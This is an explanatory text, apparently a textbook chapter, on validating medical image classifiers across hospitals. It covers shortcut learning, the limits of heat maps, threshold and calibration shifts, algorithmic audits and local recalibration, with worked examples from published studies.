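A classifier that has passed an external test may still need testing at a hospital that wants to use it, because the external test took place elsewhere. Suppose researchers test a classifier at five hospitals, with enough patients at each to make sampling error negligible, and get AUCs of 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.78. The average is 0.84, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. The AUC at a sixth hospital could be much further from 0.84. If AUCs vary between hospitals according to a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for that hospital runs from about 0.69 to 0.99.

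The interval is wide because five hospitals are too few to give a good estimate of how much results vary between hospitals. Testing at more hospitals would narrow the interval, but it would still have to cover the real variation between them. A local test measures how well the classifier works on a hospital's own patients, with its own scanners and routines.

SCARLET-1 gives a practical reason to test a classifier locally even after a good external result. With a threshold chosen for high specificity, the software found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists did in the Stockholm group, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the London group, it detected significant cancers at a similar rate to radiologists and reduced unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%. Hall reports that Saha and colleagues call local validation essential and add that a changing mix of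 patients can affect performance in ways that are not immediately apparent. Hospitals therefore also have reason to repeat the test, particularly after a change of scanner, software version or referral policy.

The main weakness of local validation is its small sample size. A hospital with 30 diseased and 270 healthy patients could detect a fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.70, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 would run from about 0.59 to 0.81. It could not reliably detect a fall to 0.80. A test this small can reveal a large drop in performance, but a pass does not show that the classifier works as well as its developers reported. Small hospitals can collect cases over a longer period or pool results with hospitals that use the same scanners and see similar patients.

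*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a method that partly makes up for the shortage of cases. The method systematically varies the settings of CT scans and measures how a lung-nodule detector already in use responds. A hospital could use it to learn which scanner settings to avoid before seeing many patients with nodules. The method does not show how the detector performs on a different mix of patients.

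Local validation cannot replace testing at other hospitals. If a hospital marks its sickest patients' X-rays, a classifier that responds to the marks may pass every local test. An external test is better at revealing such reliance on one hospital's habits, although a local test better estimates how many of the hospital's own patients the classifier will label correctly. A sensible buyer would ask for results from several outside hospitals before paying for a classifier, then run it on consecutive local patients without showing doctors its output. Each repeat of the local test needs patients whom the hospital has not already used to adjust the classifier's threshold.

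## When the outside test set contains the same shortcut

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still score well at several outside hospitals if they share that shortcut with the hospital that supplied the training data. Suppose the marker-reader is tested at a second hospital with a slightly less strict version of the same habit, where the marker appears on 90% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. A five-point fall looks ordinary compared with those in published reviews, and a classifier that detected the disease itself with 90% accuracy would get the same score there. Testing at ten more hospitals with this habit would not show which kind of classifier was being tested.

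Hospitals can share shortcuts because they follow similar practices. Chest drains and bedside X-rays are common in many countries, and any clinic might make pen marks on skin lesions, which Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues list as another shortcut. Researchers can also create a shared shortcut by assembling the outside test set the same way as the training set.

### Covid X-rays from separate sources

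Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of Covid patients were available, and several teams trained networks on positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that such networks had learned to recognise which collection an image came from. According to the University of Washington's Allen School, where the three worked, they trained several networks on data assembled in the same way as in the published work. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their performance on a second dataset, which stood in for new hospitals.

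The researchers then trained networks on the second dataset, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts because its images came from a single region. These networks also did much worse on outside data. Heat maps showed that the networks responded to the tokens that mark left and right, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes as well as the lungs and sometimes instead of them. At least one network of this type, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnose Covid with a laboratory test.

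The half of the performance that survived may still come from shortcuts rather than real signs of Covid. DeGrave (2024) warns in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that tests on outside data can miss shortcuts, because some persist from one source to the next. Age could be one of them. A network that raises its Covid score whenever a patient looks elderly will keep part of its performance wherever Covid patients are older than the other patients.

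### Contrast and sharpness

Some shortcuts, such as contrast and sharpness, cannot be cropped out of an X-ray because they affect the whole image, including the signs of disease. They depend on the machine, the manufacturer's software and the technologist's settings. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check for such shortcuts before training a classifier.

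The researchers randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and changed the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only about sharpness, since none of the patients had a recorded finding. They trained a second kind of network on contrast in the same way. They then tested both kinds on Covid X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group that had collected positive and negative cases at the same hospitals in the same months. On the original images, the networks could barely separate Covid from other cases (AUC 0.47 to 0.56). When the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one group's images, the networks separated the groups perfectly.

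The sharpness and contrast networks had learned nothing about Covid, but on COVIDx, a public collection, they separated Covid cases from the others with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81 respectively. On three other collections, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary Covid classifiers on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford X-rays, with these AUCs:

| Trained on | Own test set | University of Wisconsin | Valencia, 11 hospitals | MIDRC, many institutions |
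|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A buyer comparing internal scores would have chosen the wrong classifier. The outside tests revealed its weakness because contrast and sharpness were almost unrelated to the diagnosis in those three collections. On another collection merged from similar sources, it might have reached an AUC of about 0.84 using sharpness alone. Contrast and sharpness probably do not fully explain the perfect internal score, so the COVIDx classifier may have used other shortcuts too.

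### What a heat map measures

A high score on an outside test set may not rule out a shortcut, so researchers also try to find out which parts of an image a classifier responds to. A heat map colours each part by its contribution to the classifier's output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and others blank out or blur small areas and measure the effect.

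Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set out the arithmetic for Grad-CAM, a popular method, in one common type of network. The last layers of such a network hold a grid of H by W positions. Let Aₖ(u,v) be the strength of feature k at position (u,v), and wₖ the weight that the network gives this feature. Before Grad-CAM drops the negative values, the map is, up to a constant factor,

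M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v), and its values add up to HW(z − b)

where z is the network's raw score for the disease and b is a constant. The map is therefore the score itself, spread out over the picture. It shows where the evidence lies but not whether the evidence is a sign of disease, and a chest drain lies in much the same place as the collapsed lung it treats.

A heat map can also highlight something the network does not use as evidence. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using images with a faint watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes, which shows that these networks used it as a shortcut. Networks trained with it on half of each class scored about the same however the researchers changed the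 watermark.

All five heat-map methods highlighted the watermark in every group. Its presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while the training condition explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which does not use the network. X-rays differ from pet photographs, but they do contain bright letters and tokens with sharp edges.

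Heat maps can also miss a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. When they knew which feature to look for and tested images that contained it, heat maps revealed the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. On images without the added feature, the heat maps of networks that relied on it were too similar to those of normal networks to reveal the problem.

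They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. No type of explanation helped the unwarned participants detect that the classifier relied on a shortcut. Only one method helped those who were warned, and only when the shortcut was visible. That method measures how the classifier's score responds to a concept the user specifies in advance.

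Checking heat maps for many images is better than checking them for a few. DeGrave notes that developers of Covid classifiers had published only one to three heat maps each, and Janizek told the Allen School that the problems become clear only over many X-rays. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) propose automating this. They divide every image into regions, rank the regions by importance across the whole dataset, and compare the rankings of three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected trait. The balanced network should help with the problem that Clark and colleagues found, because an eye-catching mark would rank high in its maps too. However, the method requires that someone has already recorded the suspected trait.

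### Can a heat map warn of a wrong answer?

A doctor can also use a heat map to judge whether the classifier is right about one patient. Chapagai and colleagues tested this use with two networks trained on ChestX-ray14, recording 303,768 decisions by each on X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. For every map, they divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the picture the chest occupied, so evenly spread heat would give a value of 1. If plausible maps accompany correct answers, correct flags should have higher values than wrong ones.

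The table gives the AUC for separating the correct flags from the wrong ones made by the network with the more focused maps. Confidence here means how far the score was above the threshold.

| X-rays from | Ranked by heat inside the chest | Ranked by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Fewer than 3% of this network's flags had a value below 1, although about half or more of the flags were wrong at each site. False alarms, like correct flags, usually came with maps centred on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues then combined the maps with confidence, using a formula fitted at the training hospital. This made wrong flags slightly harder to detect in Hanoi, because concentrated maps were associated with errors at the training hospital but with correct answers in Hanoi. They suspect that much of this reversal came from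 a different mix of findings. They tested only one way of summarising a map, and no radiologists took part, so a trained reader might notice something that this number doesn't capture.

### Hiding and replacing parts of the image

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the score changes. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the lungs in X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection. Networks trained and tested on images with a box covering the lungs and everything between them still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60.

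Networks trained on whole X-rays also gave strange results for effusion. The 2024 version of *Mask of truth* reports an AUC of 0.86 with the lungs hidden and 0.47 with only the lungs visible. The second figure is hard to interpret, since a network may fail on cut-out lungs simply because it has never seen such an image. When a box that included the area around the lungs was left visible, the AUC rose to 0.91. Effusion collects at the edge of the lung, so part of what is useful in that surrounding area may be a real sign of disease.

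The researchers also took the networks trained on X-rays with the lungs hidden and tested them on whole X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the American collection. For four of the five findings the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.55, so most of what these networks had learned did not transfer. For effusion it was 0.63. Either some fluid had remained visible outside the hidden area, or a shortcut learned from the Spanish X-rays also worked on the American ones, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

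Hiding part of an image can create a new shortcut. One network had to detect glaucoma from retinal photographs in which only the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye, was visible. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in one of the two classes, the network's AUC rose to 1.0. It was responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

Adding a suspected feature avoids most of these problems, because the anatomy stays in place. To establish which of their networks relied on a planted feature, Adebayo and colleagues inserted it into images that lacked it and counted how often each network switched to the linked class. They called a network spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. They used this test as the standard for judging the explanations. DeGrave describes a similar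 test on real skin. Investigators ran a skin-cancer program approved for sale in Europe on lesions before and after marking them with surgical ink, and found that its output depended partly on the ink. Each lesion was the same both times, so a difference in its appearance could not explain the change.

### Generated X-rays

Some features are too complicated to paste in by hand, so researchers use image generators. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, edit real chest X-rays to follow written requests, such as one to add a lung mass. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested change appeared in 89% to 99% of cases.

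Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and checked whether the predictions for other findings changed. In every model they tested, some predictions changed when they should not have. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the predictions for hernia. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Test data from another hospital could easily contain the same shortcut, because patients with one serious disease tend to have others wherever they are treated.

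The edits can change more than the intended finding. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those for each other finding, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in these images was often right. The editor also builds on the image generator RoentGen, and Zhang and colleagues' contrast network could tell RoentGen's images from real ones almost perfectly. Cooke and colleagues found no major change in brightness after editing, but a classifier might still react to traces of the generator. The safest control is to run the editor without adding a disease and check that the score does not change.

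Another approach, CycleGAN, trains generators to turn positive images into negative-looking ones without using any classifier. DeGrave points out that these generators learn the differences between two groups of images. Their output is a good source of possible shortcuts, but only a further test can show that a particular classifier uses them.

### Should explanations be a condition of clinical use?

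Many people think a medical classifier should come with an explanation. Chapagai and colleagues note that international guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability as one of its six principles. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports that 88% of 33 surveyed physicians agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. DeGrave argues that understanding how a classifier reaches its output would help regulators assess it, doctors decide whether to trust it, and developers improve it.

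Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reject such a requirement. They argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or protection from bias in doctors' decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough internal and external validation as a more direct way to reach those goals.

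The evidence suggests that explanations do not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model's errors on individual patients. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* describes a randomized study in which clinicians in 13 American states assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure with help from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The explanations showed the biased models responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. They still did not help clinicians recover from the resulting loss of accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of Wagner and Schlippe's participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested, though this does not show that the explanations caused the trust.

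The case for explanations is stronger when developers use them to search for shortcuts before release. The Washington team's heat maps suggested tokens and corners as possible shortcuts, which anyone could then test by editing images. External validation, the alternative that Ghassemi and colleagues propose, will not by itself catch a shortcut that both hospitals share. But a rule that only required an explanation would not solve this, because a developer could satisfy it with a few heat maps centred on the lungs. A more useful rule would require evidence that the output stays nearly the same when someone adds or removes each suspected shortcut. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of 173 papers by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, concludes that most machine-learning studies in the field neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

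### Choosing an outside test set that breaks the link

An outside test set should not contain the suspected link between a feature and the diagnosis. Using images from another hospital or country is not enough to ensure this.

| Suspected link | Outside set that may keep it | Outside set that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and healthy images came from different archives | Another merged collection | Sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals and months |
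| Sicker patients had bedside X-rays | A hospital with the same routine | Bedside X-rays only, with and without the disease |
| Treatment left a visible trace | Any hospital that treats the disease the same way | Images taken before treatment |
| Sick patients were older | A hospital with the same age pattern | Sick and healthy patients of similar ages |

Before running the classifier on a proposed test set, researchers can calculate the AUC of a rule based only on the suspected feature, using the same formula as for the rule based on the hospital. At the second hospital described at the start of this section, that AUC is 0.90, so researchers can't tell from a good score there whether the classifier depends on the marker. At a hospital where the marker appears on 40% of diseased and 35% of healthy images, the rule's AUC is 0.525, so a classifier that scores 0.90 there must be using something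 besides the marker.

To check for features that nobody recorded, researchers can run networks like Zhang and colleagues' on the proposed test set, or train a network on the set's images with the body erased. If a network scores far above 0.5 without access to the disease, they should look for a different test set.

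## Checking threshold, calibration and errors at the place of use

A classifier can keep a high AUC on a test set that removes every suspected spurious correlation and still be unsafe at the hospital that installs it. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks patients, but doctors see whether a patient is flagged, which also depends on the threshold.

### How scores can shift while AUC stays the same

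The invented hospital's pneumonia classifier caught 85 of 100 pneumonias and raised 90 false alarms among 900 other patients. Suppose its raw scores, before the computer converts them to a scale from 0 to 1, follow bell curves of the same width in both groups. The pneumonia patients' average must then be 2.32 standard deviations above the other patients' average to produce those results, and the AUC is 0.95. Now suppose a second hospital's machines make slightly darker images, which shifts every raw score by one standard deviation.

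| Raw scores at the second hospital | AUC | Pneumonias flagged, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.95 | 85 | 90 |
| All lower by one standard deviation | 0.95 | 51 | 10 |
| All higher by one standard deviation | 0.95 | 98 | 350 |

Adding the same amount to every score does not change which of two patients scores higher, so AUC stays the same. Someone who saw only the AUC of 0.95 would not know whether the classifier was missing half the pneumonias or flagging more than a third of the patients without pneumonia.

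Chapagai and colleagues measured shifts like these when they tested two networks outside their training hospital, at Stanford and Hanoi, without changing the thresholds. At Stanford, one network's average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But its sensitivity to edema (fluid in the lung tissue) fell from 42% to 0.8%, or one case in 121, although its AUC for edema was still above 0.82. Its sensitivity to an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%. The other network's sensitivity to collapsed lung tissue rose from 50% to 70%. A hospital therefore cannot apply one correction to every finding. Some of these changes may come from the labels, because a program extracted the training hospital's labels from reports, while radiologists labelled the Stanford X-rays by consensus.

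A threshold can also preserve specificity and lose sensitivity. *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of MRI scans of pancreatic cysts, set thresholds to give a specificity of at least 90% on validation data. At an outside centre, one network had a specificity of 92.4% and an accuracy of 85.6%, but a sensitivity of 12.5%. Those percentages would fit 2 detections among 16 positive cases, so the true sensitivity is very uncertain.

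Thresholds sometimes transfer between hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* reports no differences in sensitivity or specificity between the hospitals. A buyer can't tell in advance whether a threshold will transfer.

### One classifier at two prevalences

Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the positive predictive value (PPV) changes with the prevalence, π:

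PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

In Zech and colleagues' study, about 34% of X-rays from Mount Sinai had a pneumonia label, compared with 1% from Indiana. The table shows how a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would classify 1,000 patients at each prevalence.

| | Prevalence 34% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 340 | 10 |
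| Correct flags | 306 | 9 |
| Missed pneumonias | 34 | 1 |
| False alarms | 66 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 8% |

At 1% prevalence, eleven of every twelve flags are false, so only about 8% are correct. To bring that back to 82% while still catching 90% of pneumonias, the classifier would need a specificity of 99.8%. Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. A second look by a radiologist takes a few minutes, but a biopsy can injure the patient.

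Accuracy, the F1 score and the Matthews correlation also change with prevalence, according to *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023). Balanced accuracy does not, so it is 90% in both columns. Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy are therefore safer for comparing two hospitals, and each hospital can then calculate the positive predictive value for its own prevalence. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may change too, because a hospital with few sick patients may also see milder disease.

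### The Adelaide hip-fracture detector

A detector trained on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital passed nearly every test of how well it ranked cases, but failed when tested at its decision threshold. Most of the results below come from *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022).

| Test | AUC | Other results |
|---|---|---|
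| New emergency patients in Adelaide, 4,577 hips | 0.994 | Sensitivity 94.5%, specificity 99.1% |
| Patients matched on recorded traits | 0.99 | |
| 38 subtle fractures | | Sensitivity 90.0% |
| Comparison with radiologists, 200 hips with fractures and 200 without | 0.994 | Radiologists' AUC 0.969 |
| Stanford, 40 hips with fractures and 41 without | 0.980 | Sensitivity 75.0%, specificity 100% |
| Audit of errors on the 400 hips | | Wrong on 3 of 6 hips with abnormal bones |

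Badgeley and colleagues ran the matched re-test after matching had reduced their own classifier to chance performance. The Adelaide detector's AUC did not change significantly (p = 0.14), so the detector probably did not depend on the traits they could match. The 90.0% sensitivity for subtle fractures comes from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' earlier study of hidden stratification, which also reported 91.1% for 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. Overall sensitivity in that study was 98.1%, higher than the 94.5% in the table, probably because the two studies used different thresholds.

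The comparison with five radiologists favored the detector partly because of how the researchers scored the answers. A radiologist could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture", or one of two uncertain options, both of which meant requesting another scan. Only "definitely fracture" counted as positive. When the researchers also counted uncertain fracture readings, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a 95% interval that includes the detector's 0.994. The radiologists also had no information about the patients' symptoms. On the nine subtle fractures in this set, they did better than the detector (0.982 against 0.964). Nine cases are too few to establish who is better at detecting subtle fractures, but these are the fractures emergency doctors most need help with.

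The researchers used the development data to set the detector's threshold at 0.62, which matched the best radiologist's sensitivity of about 95% (Oakden-Rayner, 2022, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*). At Stanford, the detector missed 10 of the 40 fractures at this threshold. The 95% interval for its sensitivity there runs from about 60% to 86%, so the small sample does not explain the drop. The researchers concluded that this drop would make the detector "clinically unusable" at the new site, even though its AUC had not changed significantly.

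After seeing these results, the researchers looked for a threshold that would restore the sensitivity, and had to lower it from 0.62 to 0.0001. Sensitivity was then 97.4% and specificity 87.8%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose and tested the threshold on the same images. To catch more than 95% of 40 fractures, a detector can miss only one, so the threshold depended on the one or two fractures with the lowest scores.

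Oakden-Rayner does not explain the shift and writes that a model with a stable AUC should, at face value, also have fairly stable sensitivity and specificity. The example of the darker pictures shows why sensitivity and specificity can change even when AUC is stable, but it does not show what lowered the scores at Stanford. The higher share of fractures in the Stanford set cannot be the cause by itself, because sensitivity is measured only on fractured hips.

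### The medical algorithmic audit

An audit revealed the errors on abnormal bones. Auditors look for a classifier's worst mistakes instead of measuring its average performance. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a procedure from the technology industry that both developers and hospitals can follow.

1. Scoping: state what the classifier is for, how it should improve care, and which outcomes are unacceptable.
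2. Mapping: list the ways in which the classifier, its input or the clinical routine around it could fail, and rank them by risk.
3. Collecting: gather the test data, a description of the training data, earlier test results and, if possible, access to the classifier.
4. Testing: search for errors by exploratory error analysis, subgroup testing and adversarial testing.
5. Reflecting: decide whether to use the classifier and with what changes, and report the findings.

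For the ranking in step 2, the Adelaide team scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill a patient, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The combined score only helps auditors decide what to examine first, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

Exploratory error analysis, a kind of error auditing, revealed the problem with chest drains. On the 400 Adelaide hips, the detector missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. A radiologist noticed that several of these ten X-rays showed abnormal bones and searched the whole set for similar ones. Six showed either Paget's disease, which disturbs bone growth, or a badly deformed hip joint. The detector was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. It also missed a fracture whose broken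 ends were far out of place, which a doctor would be very unlikely to miss.

Three errors in six cases would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 12% to 88%, and the radiologist defined the group after seeing the errors, so the result is a reason to collect more such cases, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge. If more cases confirm it, the hospital could stop using the detector on patients with deformed hips. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026), which tested another tool at several hospitals, also reports trouble with unusual bones, with lower specificity in patients with old fractures. Most of the fractures the tool missed were subtle.

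In subgroup testing, auditors first name the groups to be tested, which may be defined by the patient, such as by age and sex, or by the task, such as by type of fracture or scanner. Liu and colleagues cite a program for diabetic eye disease that Ting and colleagues tested on ten outside groups of patients. Its sensitivity was above 91% in every group, but its specificity ranged from 73% to 92%, so false alarms were more than three times as common in some groups as in others.

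Scores can shift between groups of patients, as they do between hospitals. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes the differences it studies to the use of one threshold for everyone. If women's scores are lower than men's, a classifier with a shared threshold will miss a larger share of disease in women, even when it ranks both groups equally well. Subgroup tests should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold. The Adelaide tables give only AUCs for each age group and fracture type. The AUC of 0.988 for patients over 80 suggests that the detector ranks them well, but it does not show how many of these patients' fractures the detector would miss.

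Adversarial testing means changing the input to find out what makes the classifier fail, as in the test with surgical ink on skin lesions. Auditors need a way to submit altered images and read the scores, but rarely need the classifier's code. Liu and colleagues think developers should provide this way of testing.

The problems an audit can find depend on which images the auditors have. The Adelaide team found the problem with abnormal bones by auditing X-rays from its own hospital, but it could not have found the threshold problem in those X-rays, because the threshold worked well in Adelaide.

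### Confidence on a second collection of X-rays

A hospital that wants probabilities, not just flags, also has to check the classifier's calibration. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to calibration when a classifier is used on a different dataset. They trained two networks on Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested them on MIMIC-CXR.

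| Network and finding | AUC, CheXpert | AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Confidence when wrong, before recalibration | After recalibration on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

DenseNet-121 detected pneumothorax better than the other network on CheXpert but worse on MIMIC-CXR. If this reversal is real, a hospital choosing by the original test would have picked the wrong network. The reversal is uncertain because the CheXpert test had only 202 X-rays and the two networks' intervals overlap on both collections. DenseNet-121 was also still ahead on the 147 MIMIC-CXR X-rays with no other recorded disease. The fall in AUC for effusion is more certain because neither network's intervals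 overlap between the two collections.

The last two columns show the effect of temperature scaling, a common method of recalibration. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, which the researchers choose so that the predicted probabilities best fit the outcomes. On CheXpert, both networks produced probabilities that were too close to 0.5, so the best T was below 1, which moves probabilities towards 0 or 1. With DenseNet-121's T of 0.764 for effusion, a predicted probability of 0.80 becomes 0.86.

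Zhang and colleagues emphasise that confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases. This had to happen once T was below 1, because the method then makes every answer more confident without changing any of them. The more informative result is that recalibration on CheXpert brought no consistent improvement on MIMIC-CXR. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency barely changed, and for ResNet-50 on effusion it stayed at 0.18. A hospital therefore needs its own cases to check whether findings given a probability of 80% are present about 80% of the time.

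### Adjusting a classifier to local patients

A hospital can correct a classifier's threshold or probabilities without retraining the network. The methods differ in what they need.

| Method | What the hospital needs | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the probabilities for prevalence | An estimate of local prevalence | Images of sick or healthy patients look different from those at the original site |
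| Match the spread of scores to the original site's | Local images without diagnoses | Prevalence differs between the sites |
| Choose a new threshold | Local images with diagnoses | There are too few diseased cases |
| Fit a new curve from scores to probabilities | Local images with diagnoses | The same, or the curve has the wrong shape |

The prevalence correction uses Kina and Petersen's formula for chest drains, with the new hospital's prevalence as the reference. If a classifier is well calibrated at 34% prevalence, the formula lowers a 50% prediction to about 2% at a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which examines 30 medical classification tasks, recommends first estimating the prevalence at the new site. It found that ignoring a change in prevalence led to poor calibration, poor decisions and misleading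 scores.

Matching scores requires no diagnoses, but it can make matters worse. With a single threshold, it means flagging the same share of cases as before. At the invented hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients had pneumonia and 175 were flagged. At a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 have pneumonia, flagging 175 would produce at least 155 false alarms.

*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports this effect for classifiers that look for dividing cells in tissue. On a new scanner, matching raised one network's F1 score from 0.725 to 0.760, almost as high as the score with a threshold chosen using labels. When the researchers resampled the cells so that only 20% were dividing, compared with 32% to 45% on the original scanners, matching lowered the score from 0.609 to 0.566, while the threshold chosen using labels raised it to 0.666.

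A hospital that uses labels to choose a threshold first has to decide what it wants to achieve. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on a random 10% of the new images (48 to 102 images) and measures the result on the other 90%. Keeping the two sets apart avoids the optimism in the second Stanford result. The sum weights sensitivity and specificity equally, but a hospital may care more about missed cancers than about false alarms. It can instead choose the sensitivity it wants, and for a sensitivity of 90% it sets the threshold so that nine tenths of its diseased cases score above it.

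The number of diseased cases determines how reliable such a threshold is. If the hospital has set the threshold to catch exactly 90% of its own diseased cases, the sensitivity on future patients has a 95% probability of falling within the range given in the table.

| Diseased cases used | Sensitivity on future patients | Consecutive patients needed at 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
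| 20 | 68% to 97% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 78% to 95% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Fifty cases would have been enough to detect and largely correct a shift like the one at Stanford, but too few to guarantee a sensitivity of 90%.

Correcting probabilities can take fewer cases. Platt scaling, the usual method, fits only two numbers, a and b, to the local cases:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

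*MedJev* (2026) recalibrated predictions of death in hospital, a task that does not involve reading images. With 50 labelled patients, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 0.286 to about 0.03. Fifty patients would be too few for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred, because most such samples would contain one case or none.

Tuberculosis programmes have long faced this problem, because many use software to decide which people with a suspicious chest X-ray should have a laboratory test. The World Health Organization advises each programme to calibrate the threshold locally. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, warns that no single threshold gives the same results across products, versions and uses. It reports that, in preliminary results for one program, a threshold of 50 caught 97% of cases with version 6 and 90%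 with version 7. Version 7 also spared 52% of people the laboratory test, compared with 30% for version 6. A hospital that installs an update but keeps its old threshold may therefore unintentionally start missing more patients.

A small programme may not be able to run a full calibration study. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) developed a more practical approach for a screening project in Manila, described in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*. The programme starts with a threshold that suits its aims and budget, then adjusts it as test results come in.

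Local adjustment often recovers only part of the performance a classifier has lost. *CalibCause* (2026) describes a network that grades diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. The study measured agreement with human graders by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The network scored 0.524 on images from a source absent from its training data, while a network also trained on that source scored 0.746. Resetting the four boundaries between grades using 200 local images raised the score to 0.597, recovering a third of the difference. The rest of the difference came from other causes, such as differences in the images and a smaller training set.

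### Why recalibration does not remove a shortcut

Platt scaling with a positive slope b, temperature scaling, a single prevalence correction for all patients and a new threshold all leave patients in the same order. If a shortcut made the classifier rank a healthy patient above a sick one, it will still do so after any of these changes.

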